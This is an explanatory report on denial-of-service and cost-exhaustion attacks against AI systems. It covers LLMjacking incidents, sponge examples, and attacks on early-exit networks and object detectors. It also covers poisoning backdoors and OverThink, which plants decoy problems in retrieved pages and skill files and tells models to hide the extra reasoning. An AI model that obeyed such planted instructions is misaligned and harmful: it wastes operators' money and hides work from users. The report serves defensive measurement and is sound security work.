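# Denial of AI Service (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0029) and Inputs That Exhaust Computing Resources

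## What denial of AI service is and where it has happened

Denial of AI service is an attack on the availability of an AI system, meaning its ability to answer legitimate users in time. The attacker slows the system down, knocks it out, or makes it too expensive for its owner to keep running. The name comes from the denial-of-service attacks on websites since the 1990s, in which an attacker sends a server more traffic than it can handle. When the traffic comes from many machines at once, the attack is called distributed denial of service (DDoS). AI systems can be overloaded in the same way, but they are also vulnerable because the work needed to answer a single request varies enormously and the sender has considerable control over it.

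### What a request costs

Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first processes the whole input, then writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each new token. Models run on graphics processors or similar chips, which are scarce and expensive. During each request, the server keeps intermediate results in the chip's memory, and these take up more space as the text gets longer. One chip can handle many requests at once, but a few very long ones force the others to wait in a queue.

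A web server does about the same small amount of work each time it sends out a stored page. Some other web requests, such as searches of a large database, can be slow, and attackers have long known this. For a language model, unpredictable workloads are normal. Two questions of equal length can differ a hundredfold in the work they cause, because one gets a one-line reply and the other sets off pages of reasoning. The size and number of incoming messages, which conventional flood defences measure, are therefore a poor guide to the load.

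A rough formula for the cost of one request is

$$\text{cost} \approx p \times (T_{\text{input}} + T_{\text{reasoning}} + T_{\text{output}})$$

where *p* is the price per token and each *T* is a number of tokens. Reasoning tokens are the ones a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem, before its final answer. The user may never see them, but somebody has to pay for computing them. The formula is approximate because providers usually charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. Take an invented price of $10 per million tokens. A question of 500 tokens with an answer of 500 tokens costs one cent. A question of the same length that leads the model to write 50,000 tokens costs about 50 cents.

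Who pays for extra tokens depends on the contract. Under a flat subscription, the customer pays a fixed amount, so the provider bears the extra cost. Under metered billing, the account holder pays, and is often not the person typing. For example, a shop that puts a chatbot on its website pays for every question that strangers ask it. A firm that runs a model on its own machines isn't billed per token, but the extra tokens slow its service or force it to buy more hardware.

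Metered billing also tends to hide an attack while it is going on, so the victim may not learn of it until the invoice arrives. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many providers don't limit the tokens an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and add up the charges at the end of a billing cycle.

### Three routes, and two ways of counting the damage

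An attacker can flood a service with ordinary requests, or send a small number of requests that each take far more computing resources to process than they appear to need. Researchers call one kind of these resource-heavy requests "sponge examples". An attacker can also steal someone's credentials and run models on the victim's account, in which case the requests may be ordinary and the attacker may not intend to disrupt anything.

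Each route takes different evidence to detect. A flood shows up in the request count. A few requests that each use a lot of computing may not, and detecting them requires measuring tokens or processing time. Stolen use can look like a sudden rise in a customer's legitimate demand.

Research on requests that consume excessive computing resources usually reports its results as a multiple, such as "30×", but published figures mix two measures. The slowdown factor is the time or cost of an attack input divided by that of an ordinary input. The amplification ratio is the number of tokens the model produces divided by the number it was sent. The two can differ widely. Suppose an ordinary request has 500 tokens in and 500 out, and input and output tokens cost the same. An attack request with 500 tokens in and 20,000 out has an amplification ratio of 40 and a slowdown factor in cost of about 20.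 An attack request with 100,000 tokens in and 500 out has an amplification ratio of 0.005, which looks harmless, but a slowdown factor of about 100. An operator who wants to know how many such requests the system can survive needs the slowdown factor and the size of the ordinary request used to calculate it.

### How the catalogues classify it

The usual reference for attacks on AI systems is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that revises it several times a year. In the July 2026 release, Denial of AI Service is numbered AML.T0029 and listed under the tactic "Impact", which covers attacks meant to disrupt, damage or discredit a system. The definition includes both floods of requests and inputs crafted to cause heavy, useless computation. According to *ATLAS*, AI systems make good targets because they depend on specialised hardware that is already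 an expensive bottleneck.

In a related technique, Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), the attacker pushes an AI service beyond its normal load to raise the victim's costs. In March 2026 MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques: Excessive Queries (many requests that each need little computation), Resource-Intensive Queries (a few requests that each need a lot) and Agentic Resource Consumption (planted instructions that make an AI agent do unnecessary work). MITRE lists the original research paper on sponge examples under Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001). The entry for AML.T0029 has no references, so readers won't find the research on crafted inputs there.

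Denial of AI service and cost harvesting overlap considerably. Crafted inputs fall under both, and MITRE lists slow responses and unavailability among the possible effects of cost harvesting. The techniques differ in whether the attacker wants to stop the service or run up the bill, which can't be read from a server log. The same flood of requests can do either, depending on how the victim has set up the system. Users wait if capacity is fixed. If the system automatically rents more machines when it gets busy, users may notice nothing, but the owner pays for the extra machines. Security people call this second outcome denial of wallet.

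MITRE distinguishes more sharply between cost harvesting and resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing resources for their own purposes. LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense, counts as hijacking because the thief wants to use or sell the answers, and the victim's bill is a side effect. Any account of denial of wallet should still include it, because the harm to the victim is the same.

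| Route | What runs out first | Place in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary requests | Capacity, or money if the system scales up by itself | AML.T0029; AML.T0034.000 if the aim is cost |
| Few costly requests | Processing time and memory | AML.T0029; AML.T0034.001 if the aim is cost |
| Instructions that set an agent to needless work | Money spent on model and tool calls | AML.T0034.002 |
| Use of someone else's account | Money, and the account's quota | Resource hijacking, which MITRE distinguishes from AML.T0034 |

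MITRE also grades each technique's maturity. "Feasible" means roughly that researchers have shown the technique can work, "Demonstrated" that someone has shown it working against a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in real attacks. MITRE grades AML.T0029 as Demonstrated, and Cost Harvesting and its three sub-techniques as only Feasible.

The other commonly used list is from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The fourth entry in the 2023 list was Model Denial of Service. OWASP's *LLM04* described an attacker who uses the model in a way that consumes an exceptional amount of resources, which worsens service for everyone and may raise costs. Sauter notes in *Beyond DoS* that the 2025 list replaced that entry with Unbounded Consumption, at number ten.

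OWASP's earlier entry, Model Denial of Service, described an attack. It was renamed *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* and now describes an application fault that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. OWASP lists three harms that can result: denial of service, denial of wallet, and the copying of a model by someone who asks it enough questions to train an imitation.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026 and says it has updated rankings and research drawn from thousands of real incidents. Unbounded consumption now ranks sixth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and a report by SC Media. Its rise from tenth does not show that outages increased, because an entry can rise when others fall and, if this one has kept its 2025 scope, its ranking also reflects model theft and runaway bills.

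### The flood of November 2023

The best-known flood of an AI service hit OpenAI on 8 November 2023. ChatGPT and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, failed on and off into the following day. OpenAI had held its first developer conference two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first warned of instability because so many people were trying the new features. OpenAI later attributed the outages on its status page to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". A surge of customers and an attack look much alike from outside the company, and for some hours they may look alike from inside too.

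Anonymous Sudan, a group known for flooding websites with traffic and announcing it afterwards, said on Telegram that it had carried out the attack. It gave political reasons, mainly what it called OpenAI's bias towards Israel. OpenAI did not name an attacker in its notice. In October 2024 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of two Sudanese nationals whom it accuses of running the group, and alleged more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to damage protected computers, and one of them with damaging such computers as well. No court had tested the allegations when the department announced the case. The main reason for connecting the group with the ChatGPT outage is therefore still its own claim, and groups of this kind have an interest in claiming famous victims.

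The November 2023 episode probably reveals little about AI systems in particular. OpenAI's notice gave neither the volume of traffic nor the kind of request, and a flood can take a chatbot offline by overloading its login page without sending any extra tokens through the model. The episode is good evidence that people will attack a large AI service and can interrupt it, but hardly any evidence about crafted inputs. It also makes MITRE's grade of Demonstrated for AML.T0029 look cautious, since the technique covers plain floods and OpenAI itself reported signs of one.

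### LLMjacking and the stolen bill

Attacks using stolen accounts are much better documented. They rely on the API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to charge. Anyone who holds the key can spend the owner's money. Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, described the practice in May 2024 and named it LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), written for Sysdig, reports that in the first cases attackers took cloud credentials from a compromised system, checked which language models the account could reach, and tried to run them.

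By the summer of 2024, the attackers were using stolen credentials to enable models themselves, rather than using only those the victim had already enabled. CyberInsider reports that they sent more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, on 11 July 2024 alone, and that using the most expensive models of the time could cost the victim over $100,000 a day.

Attackers then began reselling access to AI systems. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, on honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Techzine describes a supply chain behind the attacks, in which automated scanners looked for exposed AI systems and others verified and monetized what they found. Morin adds that sellers offered the access on Telegram and Discord in exchange for PayPal and cryptocurrency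 payments. Because honeypots record attempts against decoys, these figures measure how active the attackers were and don't measure victims' losses.

The fullest account of losses is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and its incident-response company, Mandiant. Mandiant had handled cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport, across the Americas and Asia Pacific. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's central finding that fraudulent charges were "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" and had reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Investigators had now observed the $100,000 daily loss that CyberInsider gave as a potential cost in 2024.

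One group of attackers collected keys from public code repositories and tested each with requests for a single token of output, which cost almost nothing and set off no alarm. Another group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a misconfigured key, tried to create more keys, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. A company can suffer such an attack even if it doesn't use AI. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the victim had never turned on the AI service that produced the charges.

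One intruder got around rate limits, the caps on how much one account may use in a given time, by creating and deleting short-lived accounts. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the same intruder monitored the victim's billing page to track the financial damage. This makes it slightly harder to tell whether the case fits MITRE's description of hijacking or cost harvesting, though a thief also has good reason to watch the bill to judge how long the theft will go unnoticed.

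Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". They pool stolen keys behind a gateway, pass their customers' requests through it and meter the use. One of them, Jet Night, sold unlimited tokens for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) gives $100 to $250 as the typical price of a legitimate equivalent. Google reports that one victim incurred nearly $1 million in token costs through a reseller of this kind. It also reports more than 500,000 calls to language models in under eight hours.

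Accounts differ on whether those last two figures describe one incident. Duggan, who read Google's report, attributes both to Jet Night. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, also lists the 500,000 calls under Jet Night. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports the figures together but does not claim that the whole sum built up in those eight hours. Sugue presents them as two separate cases.

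If 500,000 calls cost $1 million, each cost $2, which buys 200,000 tokens at the invented price used earlier. An agent that rereads a large body of code at every step could use that many, but it is a lot for an average. Unit 42 has seen resellers generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly a cent a call. At that rate, 500,000 calls would cost about $5,000. And if one victim had lost nearly $1 million within eight hours, "exceeding $100,000" would be a surprisingly low figure for Google to give for its worst day. Both figures probably belong to Jet Night, and the $1 million probably took longer than eight hours to accumulate, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable cost per call or loss per hour.

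These are also the large cases. Duggan points out that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so its figures can't be treated as averages. The rate of spending differed in other cases. Duggan mentions a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, whose stolen key was used to run about $600,000 of inference over three weeks, or nearly $30,000 a day.

Unlike someone flooding a service, an LLMjacker wants it to stay up, because stolen access can be sold only while the models keep working and the owner doesn't notice. LLMjacking can still reduce availability, because the stolen requests count against the owner's quota, and an owner who discovers the theft usually has to disable the key that the legitimate application depends on.

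The victim's loss also doesn't depend on what the thief earns. At $60 a month, Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the $1 million that one victim was charged. Charges like these can put a small firm out of business. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of developers in Mexico who usually paid about $180 a month for Google's models. After somebody got hold of their key, they owed $82,000 within 48 hours, which is about 38 years of ordinary bills. They deleted the exposed keys, switched off access and asked Google for help, but had no meaningful result by the time of the report. Unit 42 finds that victims generally have very little recourse for recovering such charges.

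## Measuring the worst-case cost of one input

The harm a crafted input can do depends on how far a model's worst-case resource use exceeds its average. The gap is close to zero for an image classifier on an ordinary graphics processor, but some translation models have used 30 times their normal energy on an input of normal length. Because the gap varies so much between designs, operators need to measure it on the model and hardware they run.

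### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of crafting inputs to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. They kept the number of characters or pixels fixed, so any extra energy or time had to come from how the model processed the input, not from its size. They traced the increase to two causes.

One is additional computation steps. A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an unfamiliar string breaks into many small pieces. The 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens with a typical English vocabulary. With one typing error it takes 7, and a 16-character version broken up by slashes takes 16. A limit on characters would treat all three alike. Unfamiliar input can also lead to a longer output. In the team's analysis, the work of producing a translation grows with the product of the two lengths:

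$$\text{work} \propto T_{\text{input}} \times T_{\text{output}}$$

An input that has four times as many tokens and produces eight times as much output would then need about 32 times the work. Later attacks on language models mainly lengthen the output by keeping the model from ending it.

The other cause is that some inputs produce fewer zeros inside the network. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications. The share of zeros is called activation sparsity, and an input that lowers it makes these chips do more multiplications.

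The team searched for sponge examples in two ways. Their genetic algorithm starts with a pool of random inputs, scores each by the computing resources it uses, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth. It then joins the left part of one surviving sentence to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. In a white-box attack, where the attacker has access to the model's internals, the score can be an estimate of the operations performed. In a black-box attack, where the attacker can only send queries, the score is the measured time or energy. The second method uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's activations. It needs white-box access, and the team used it only on images because text can't change by tiny amounts.

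The table gives white-box results on a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, as multiples of the cost of natural text of the same length.

| Task and input length | Random text, energy | Sponge example, energy | Sponge example, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA), 50 characters | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC), 50 characters | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English–French translation, 15 characters | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
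| English–German translation (2018 model), 15 characters | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English–Russian translation, 15 characters | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. Shumailov and colleagues gave a factor of 10 to 200 in the abstract they first posted in 2020, and some listings still show that range.

Random strings can also use a lot of computing resources, so an attacker may not need to search for sponge examples. On a simulated chip, the sponge examples for the German and Russian models all used nearly the same energy, probably because the outputs had reached the software's length limit. If so, a higher limit would have produced a higher factor.

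An attacker who can't query the target is much less effective. Sponge examples found on one translation model raised GPU energy use on three others by only 1.8 to 2.8 times.

The best-known result comes from Microsoft Azure's translation service, which the team attacked without knowing anything about its internals. They sent inputs of 50 characters and scored each one by its response time. In four runs, the slowest responses took up to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text. Some translations ran to thousands of characters.

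I would be wrong to read the resulting factor of 6,000 as typical.

The slowdown ratio divides the slowest response time by the average, which is very small. An ordinary English–German translation took about 56 milliseconds on the team's own graphics card, so Azure's 1 millisecond may partly reflect stored answers. Against 56 milliseconds, a 6-second response would be about 107 times slower, which is still a long wait for 50 characters. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the baseline whenever it is very small, for this reason.

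### Image classifiers and skipped zeros

Image classifiers proved much harder to slow down. Shumailov and colleagues tested seven on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and sponge images cost only 1 to 3% more energy than natural photographs. A classifier usually resizes every image to the same dimensions and runs each layer once, so an attacker can't add steps. The only target left is the saving from skipped zeros, which puts a ceiling on the attack. If *r* is the energy used with skipping divided by the energy used without it, then

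$$\text{largest possible increase} = \frac{1}{r}$$

For natural images on ResNet-18, a common classifier, *r* was 0.87, so even an input that produced no zeros would have used only about 15% more resources. On ordinary graphics processors, *r* is usually close to 1 because their standard software generally doesn't skip scattered zeros, as Gu and colleagues point out.

Operators whose chips skip zeros can generate demanding test images with little computation. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that flat, evenly coloured images work well. The network's filters respond to patterns, so they all give values near zero on a flat surface. Batch normalisation, a later step, often shifts these values slightly upwards, so nearly all of them become positive and remain non-zero after ReLU. In ResNet-18, about 71% of values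 after ReLU were non-zero for such images, compared with 59% for ordinary photographs and 67% for the sponge images from either of the earlier search methods.

Spiking neural networks are more exposed because they pass information in brief pulses, on chips that use almost no energy when there is no pulse. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times on three such networks, and the predicted class stayed the same for at least 98% of samples. A sensor's battery could run down early while its answers still looked normal. The researchers estimated energy use on Intel's Loihi chip from its published energy per operation.

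### Networks that stop early

Some classifiers save time by stopping before the last layer. They have several exits, each with a provisional answer, and stop at the first exit where the confidence score passes a threshold. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack called DeepSloth that removes this saving. It adds a faint pattern to an image and adjusts it until every exit gives all labels about the same probability, so no exit reaches the threshold. Ordinary adversarial images, which cause wrong answers, often make these networks stop sooner, because a wrong answer can also have a high confidence score.

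The team scored each network's use of its early exits from 0, when it never stops early, to nearly 1, when almost every image exits immediately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a white-box attack with a new pattern for each image lowered a VGG-16 network's score from 0.77 to 0.01. A single pattern reused on every image lowered it only to 0.62.

The delay this causes depends on the deployment. The team considered a network called MSDNet, with its first exit on a small device and the rest in Amazon's cloud, a round trip of 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, the device normally sent only 5% of images to the cloud, for an average network delay of 0.5 milliseconds. On a harder set of images, it sent 67%, for an average of 7.4 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised both averages to about 11 milliseconds, roughly 22 times and 1.5 times the normal delay. The slowdown is greater when the device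 normally handles more inputs without the cloud.

These figures cover only network delay, not computing time. The paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times compares the victim's added delay with the 2 milliseconds an attacker needs to craft each image on a Tesla V100, so it is not a slowdown factor.

DeepSloth images also made SkipNet, a network that skips blocks of layers instead of using exits, less efficient. Its average saving in computation fell from about 50% to 32%. Gu and colleagues see the same weakness in newer designs that adjust how much they compute as they run, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks.

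### Object detectors

An object detector has to locate every car or pedestrian in an image. YOLOv5, a widely used family of detectors, produces up to 25,200 candidate boxes for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. It discards those with low confidence, then prunes the rest because several boxes often cover the same object. This pruning step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box, removes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats. If no boxes overlap, it has to compare every box with every other, which takes

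$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons for *n* boxes. About 80 candidates reach this step in a typical driving scene, giving 3,160 comparisons. With 19,200 candidates there are about 184 million.

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried the original sponge method on the YOLO object detector, but it failed because most of the network's activations were already non-zero. They then created a single pattern that fills any image with thousands of tiny phantom objects. It cut the detector's speed from about 40 frames a second to 16. Processing time rose to 2.5 times its normal value, an increase of about 150%, though the paper reports it as a 251% increase. In a separate test at the same attack setting, the detector found only 18% of the original objects. At a weaker setting, it found 77% of them, but processing time rose by only 45%.

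In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) simplified the attack. They found that the number of candidate boxes entering the pruning step matters far more than the number that survive it, so they designed their method only to produce as many candidates as possible. Both teams used the small version of YOLOv5 for the measurements below.

| Study and hardware | Normal time per image | Time under attack | Slowdown factor |
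|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, Quadro T1000 | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms | 2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, GeForce 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |

The Jetson NX is a small computer for devices such as robots, and the A100 is a data-centre chip. The same attack on the same model was about three times as effective on the Jetson as on the A100, so a result from one machine is weak evidence of the attack's effect on another.

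Recent work makes these attacks look less practical. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 YOLO models. The attacks didn't carry over between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model was running. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of detections left after pruning. The evaluation's conclusions about hardware are weaker because they rest on analysis rather than measurements of every attack on every platform.

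Some newer detectors don't need the pruning step, but a slow stage may still follow detection. *TrackFlood* (2026) targets one such stage, the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame. A delay there can be dangerous. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), an earlier attack called SlowTrack raised the crash rate of camera-based driving systems to 95%.

### Checking a model from outside

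An attacker who controls part of a model's training can make it expensive on every input. This is a form of poisoning, which means tampering with training data or model updates so that the finished model misbehaves. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, studied a customer who pays another company to train a model and then checks its accuracy. Normal training reduces the model's errors. Their attack also rewards it for having more active neurons, meaning neurons with a non-zero output:

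$$\min_w \left( \text{errors} - \lambda \times \text{active neurons} \right)$$

Here *w* is the model's weights, and *λ* sets how strongly the attacker favours using more computing resources over accuracy. Applying the extra term to 5% of the training samples was enough.

The largest effect was on a VGG-16 face classifier. Its energy use on a simulated zero-skipping chip rose by a factor of 1.57, close to the ceiling of 1.59 given by the formula for skipped zeros. Its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%, so an accuracy test would have raised no suspicion. On hardware that doesn't skip zeros, the same poisoning should have almost no effect on energy use.

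A contractual limit on energy use is a weak protection. Energy use varied so much among clean models that a customer couldn't know the right limit without training one, and an attacker can lower *λ* to stay just below the limit. A better check is to compare the share of active neurons in each layer with that of a trusted model of the same design, preferably one trained on similar data. Cinà and colleagues found the extra activity mainly in ReLU and max-pooling layers, where the share sometimes reached 100%. Comparing convolution layers helps little because they are nearly always active even in clean models. Further training can repair a poisoned model, but a good repair took about as much computation as training a new one.

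This comparison can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues describe a poisoned detector whose pruning step slows down only when the trigger is present, so tests with ordinary images wouldn't expose it.

### How to profile a model

The surest way to find a worst case is often to force the most resource-intensive step to its maximum, without searching for an attack. Chen and colleagues timed the pruning step directly with synthetic boxes, including sets in which none could be removed. An operator can do the same with the largest number of boxes the detector allows. For an early-exit network, switching off the exits gives the maximum computation per input. For a zero-skipping chip, running the model with skipping disabled gives *r*.

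If no such maximum is available, the operator has to search for the most demanding input, and the highest resource use found is only a lower bound. Finding an input that uses 30 times the normal resources doesn't rule out one that uses 40 times. The following procedure draws on the sponge study and on the reporting rules of Gu and colleagues. Its measurements can also be used to set the cut-off threshold that the sponge team proposed as a defence.

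1. Use the deployment hardware, with the same model version, batch size, output settings and number of simultaneous requests as the live service.
2. Collect natural, random and adversarial inputs of matching size. Choose the natural ones before looking at the attack results, so that the attack can't influence its own baseline.
3. Run the machine until its temperature settles, then send the three kinds of input in shuffled order.
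4. Record tokens, candidate boxes or active neurons as well as time and energy. These counts show why an input is expensive.
5. Report the median and the slowest 5% and 1% of responses, along with the baseline in milliseconds or joules.
6. Repeat the test with ordinary requests running alongside the adversarial ones, and measure how long the ordinary users wait.

In the sponge study, the temperature took about 30,000 samples to settle. After that, about 100 observations of each kind of input were enough to tell the kinds apart on a processor running MobileNet, a small image classifier. Without this warm-up, it took about three times as many observations.

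Caching can hide an attack because the system may answer a repeated input almost at once from a stored result. Shumailov and colleagues suspected this at Azure, where inputs that had been slow were less effective at slowing the service in later runs. Testers should switch off the cache or use fresh inputs, and then test with the cache on to see what users would experience. Sending one input a hundred times measures only the noise in the timing, not how much the timing varies between different attack inputs.

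Heat can exaggerate an attack's measured effect or hide it. A hot chip slows down to avoid damage (thermal throttling). If all the natural inputs run first and all the adversarial ones last, the adversarial inputs run on a hotter, slower chip. Throttling can also increase total energy use because the work takes longer. For image classifiers, the sponge team's energy readings on a graphics card had a standard deviation of over 15%, too much to measure a difference of 1 to 3%.

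In some of the team's black-box tests, energy and latency also differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. If natural inputs take 20 milliseconds on one server and adversarial inputs take 200 milliseconds on another, the difference between the servers may explain the entire slowdown. The operator therefore has to test both kinds of input on the same server, and should repeat the comparison on several servers before relying on the result.

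## Measuring how long language models and agents can be made to run

A language model normally keeps adding tokens to its answer until it produces an end-of-sequence token. An attacker who delays that token makes the model work longer on the request, which is how some sponge examples slowed translation models.

Two other limits can end the loop. The output cap is a fixed maximum on the tokens generated for one request. The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, counting input and output together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, combine them:

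$$T_{\text{generated}} = \min(\text{output cap},\ \text{context window} - T_{\text{input}},\ \text{natural stopping point})$$

An attack mainly delays the point at which the model would naturally stop. The worst case for one request is therefore the smaller of the other two terms. An operator can measure it without an attack by suppressing the end-of-sequence token on a test server, letting the model write up to the cap, and recording the time, memory and cost. Published attacks show how close an outsider can get to that maximum.

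### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

The early attacks needed white-box access. NMTSloth, which targets translation models, and NICGSlowDown, which targets image-captioning models, both appeared in 2022. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reports that both maximise the number of runs through the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output. The verbose images attack (2024) alters a picture's pixels so that a model that reads both pictures and text writes far more about it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 7- to 10-fold increase in latency from this attack. Crafting the image requires white-box access, but the finished image can also work on other models.

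Engorgio (2025) does the same with text. It uses a model's gradients to find a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting outputs as close to the context limit. The prompts are gibberish and work poorly on other models. When Liu and colleagues sent them to ten models without using the models' internals, the average output was between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on prompt length, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions.

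Even white-box access doesn't guarantee a long output. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, tried Engorgio on school maths problems and got outputs 1.3 times the normal length from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 3.4 times from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They attribute this to random token selection, because one unexpected token can lead the model back to a normal ending.

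Denial-of-service poisoning (P-DoS) attacks a model through its training data. A model learns when to stop from where its training examples end, so an attacker who supplies some of the fine-tuning data can teach it to keep going whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Gu and colleagues report that this produced endless output in 100% of cases with under 1% of the data poisoned, and that the effect persisted after later safety training. Tests with ordinary prompts miss it, as they do other backdoors, but an output cap still ends each reply.

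### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models are easier to exploit because they normally write thousands of tokens before answering. An attacker only needs to give the model a problem that takes many tokens to work through, and doesn't need to suppress the end-of-sequence token.

The OverThink attack (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides a decoy problem in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page or a code repository. When the user asks an ordinary question, the model also solves the decoy before answering. The planted text includes a reason to do the extra work and an instruction to leave almost no trace of it in the answer, so the user usually sees only a correct reply.

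On three models, a Sudoku decoy took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, more than harder decoys such as problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (8,923) and quantum physics questions (1,464). Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo. For most tests they used Markov decision process problems, in which the model calculates, step by step, the expected reward from a series of choices.

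The tests covered nine models and three datasets. FreshQA contains factual questions, here with a long web page attached. SQuAD contains questions about short passages, and MuSR contains long puzzles such as murder mysteries. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens under attack, with the multiple of the normal number in brackets.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
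| o1 | 7,150 (13×) | 7,440 (46×) | 6–10× |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 (13×) | 6,120 (39×) | 3–6× |
| Grok | 10,590 (11×) | 11,730 (27×) | 7–11× |
| o4-mini | 3,680 (9×) | 3,310 (36×) | 5–12× |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 (6×) | 2,940 (20×) | 5–7× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 (6×) | 4,450 (20×) | 1–2× |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 (5×) | 2,870 (20×) | 3× |
| o3-mini | 2,180 (4×) | 4,900 (35×) | 5–8× |
| Mistral | 3,600 (3×) | 3,490 (13×) | 3–5× |

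The 46-fold increase reflects o1's low normal token use on SQuAD more than the strength of the attack. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every task. It normally used 160 on SQuAD and 570 on FreshQA, so a similar number of added tokens produced very different multiples.

The bill grows by a smaller factor than the reasoning, because the customer also pays for the input. Kumar and colleagues quote prices for GPT-5.5 Pro at which an output token costs 4.5 times as much as an input token. At that ratio, o1's 13-fold increase on FreshQA would raise the cost of a question only about fourfold, because the web page in the input accounts for most of the ordinary cost. On SQuAD, the cost would rise about 34-fold.

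The decoy mostly did not reduce accuracy. o1 rose from 91% to 95% on FreshQA and answered every SQuAD question correctly with or without the decoy. But Grok fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD, and Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries.

A decoy tailored to the page it sits in can increase token use further. One such decoy made GPT-5 use about 15,500 reasoning tokens on FreshQA questions, 27.7 times the normal number, with no loss of accuracy. Because the attacker has to tailor the decoy to each page, this makes sense mainly for pages that many people's queries will retrieve.

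Decoys also worked on coding agents, which plan, write and run code. Decoys planted in a skill file (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) multiplied reasoning by 4.3 in Codex, 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode. Every program still passed its tests. Decoys in ordinary code files multiplied Claude Code's reasoning by only 1.1 but more than doubled its visible output. Agents often wrote extra files to work out the decoy, so an operator who counts only reasoning tokens would miss much of the added computation.

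The newest model in the study, Claude Fable 5, was released in June 2026. It used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. This comparison covers only tokens under attack, so it doesn't establish a higher slowdown factor. Between o3-mini and GPT-5, the slowdown factor rose on FreshQA but fell on SQuAD. At the $50 per million tokens quoted for Fable 5, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents per question.

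### Short questions with very long answers

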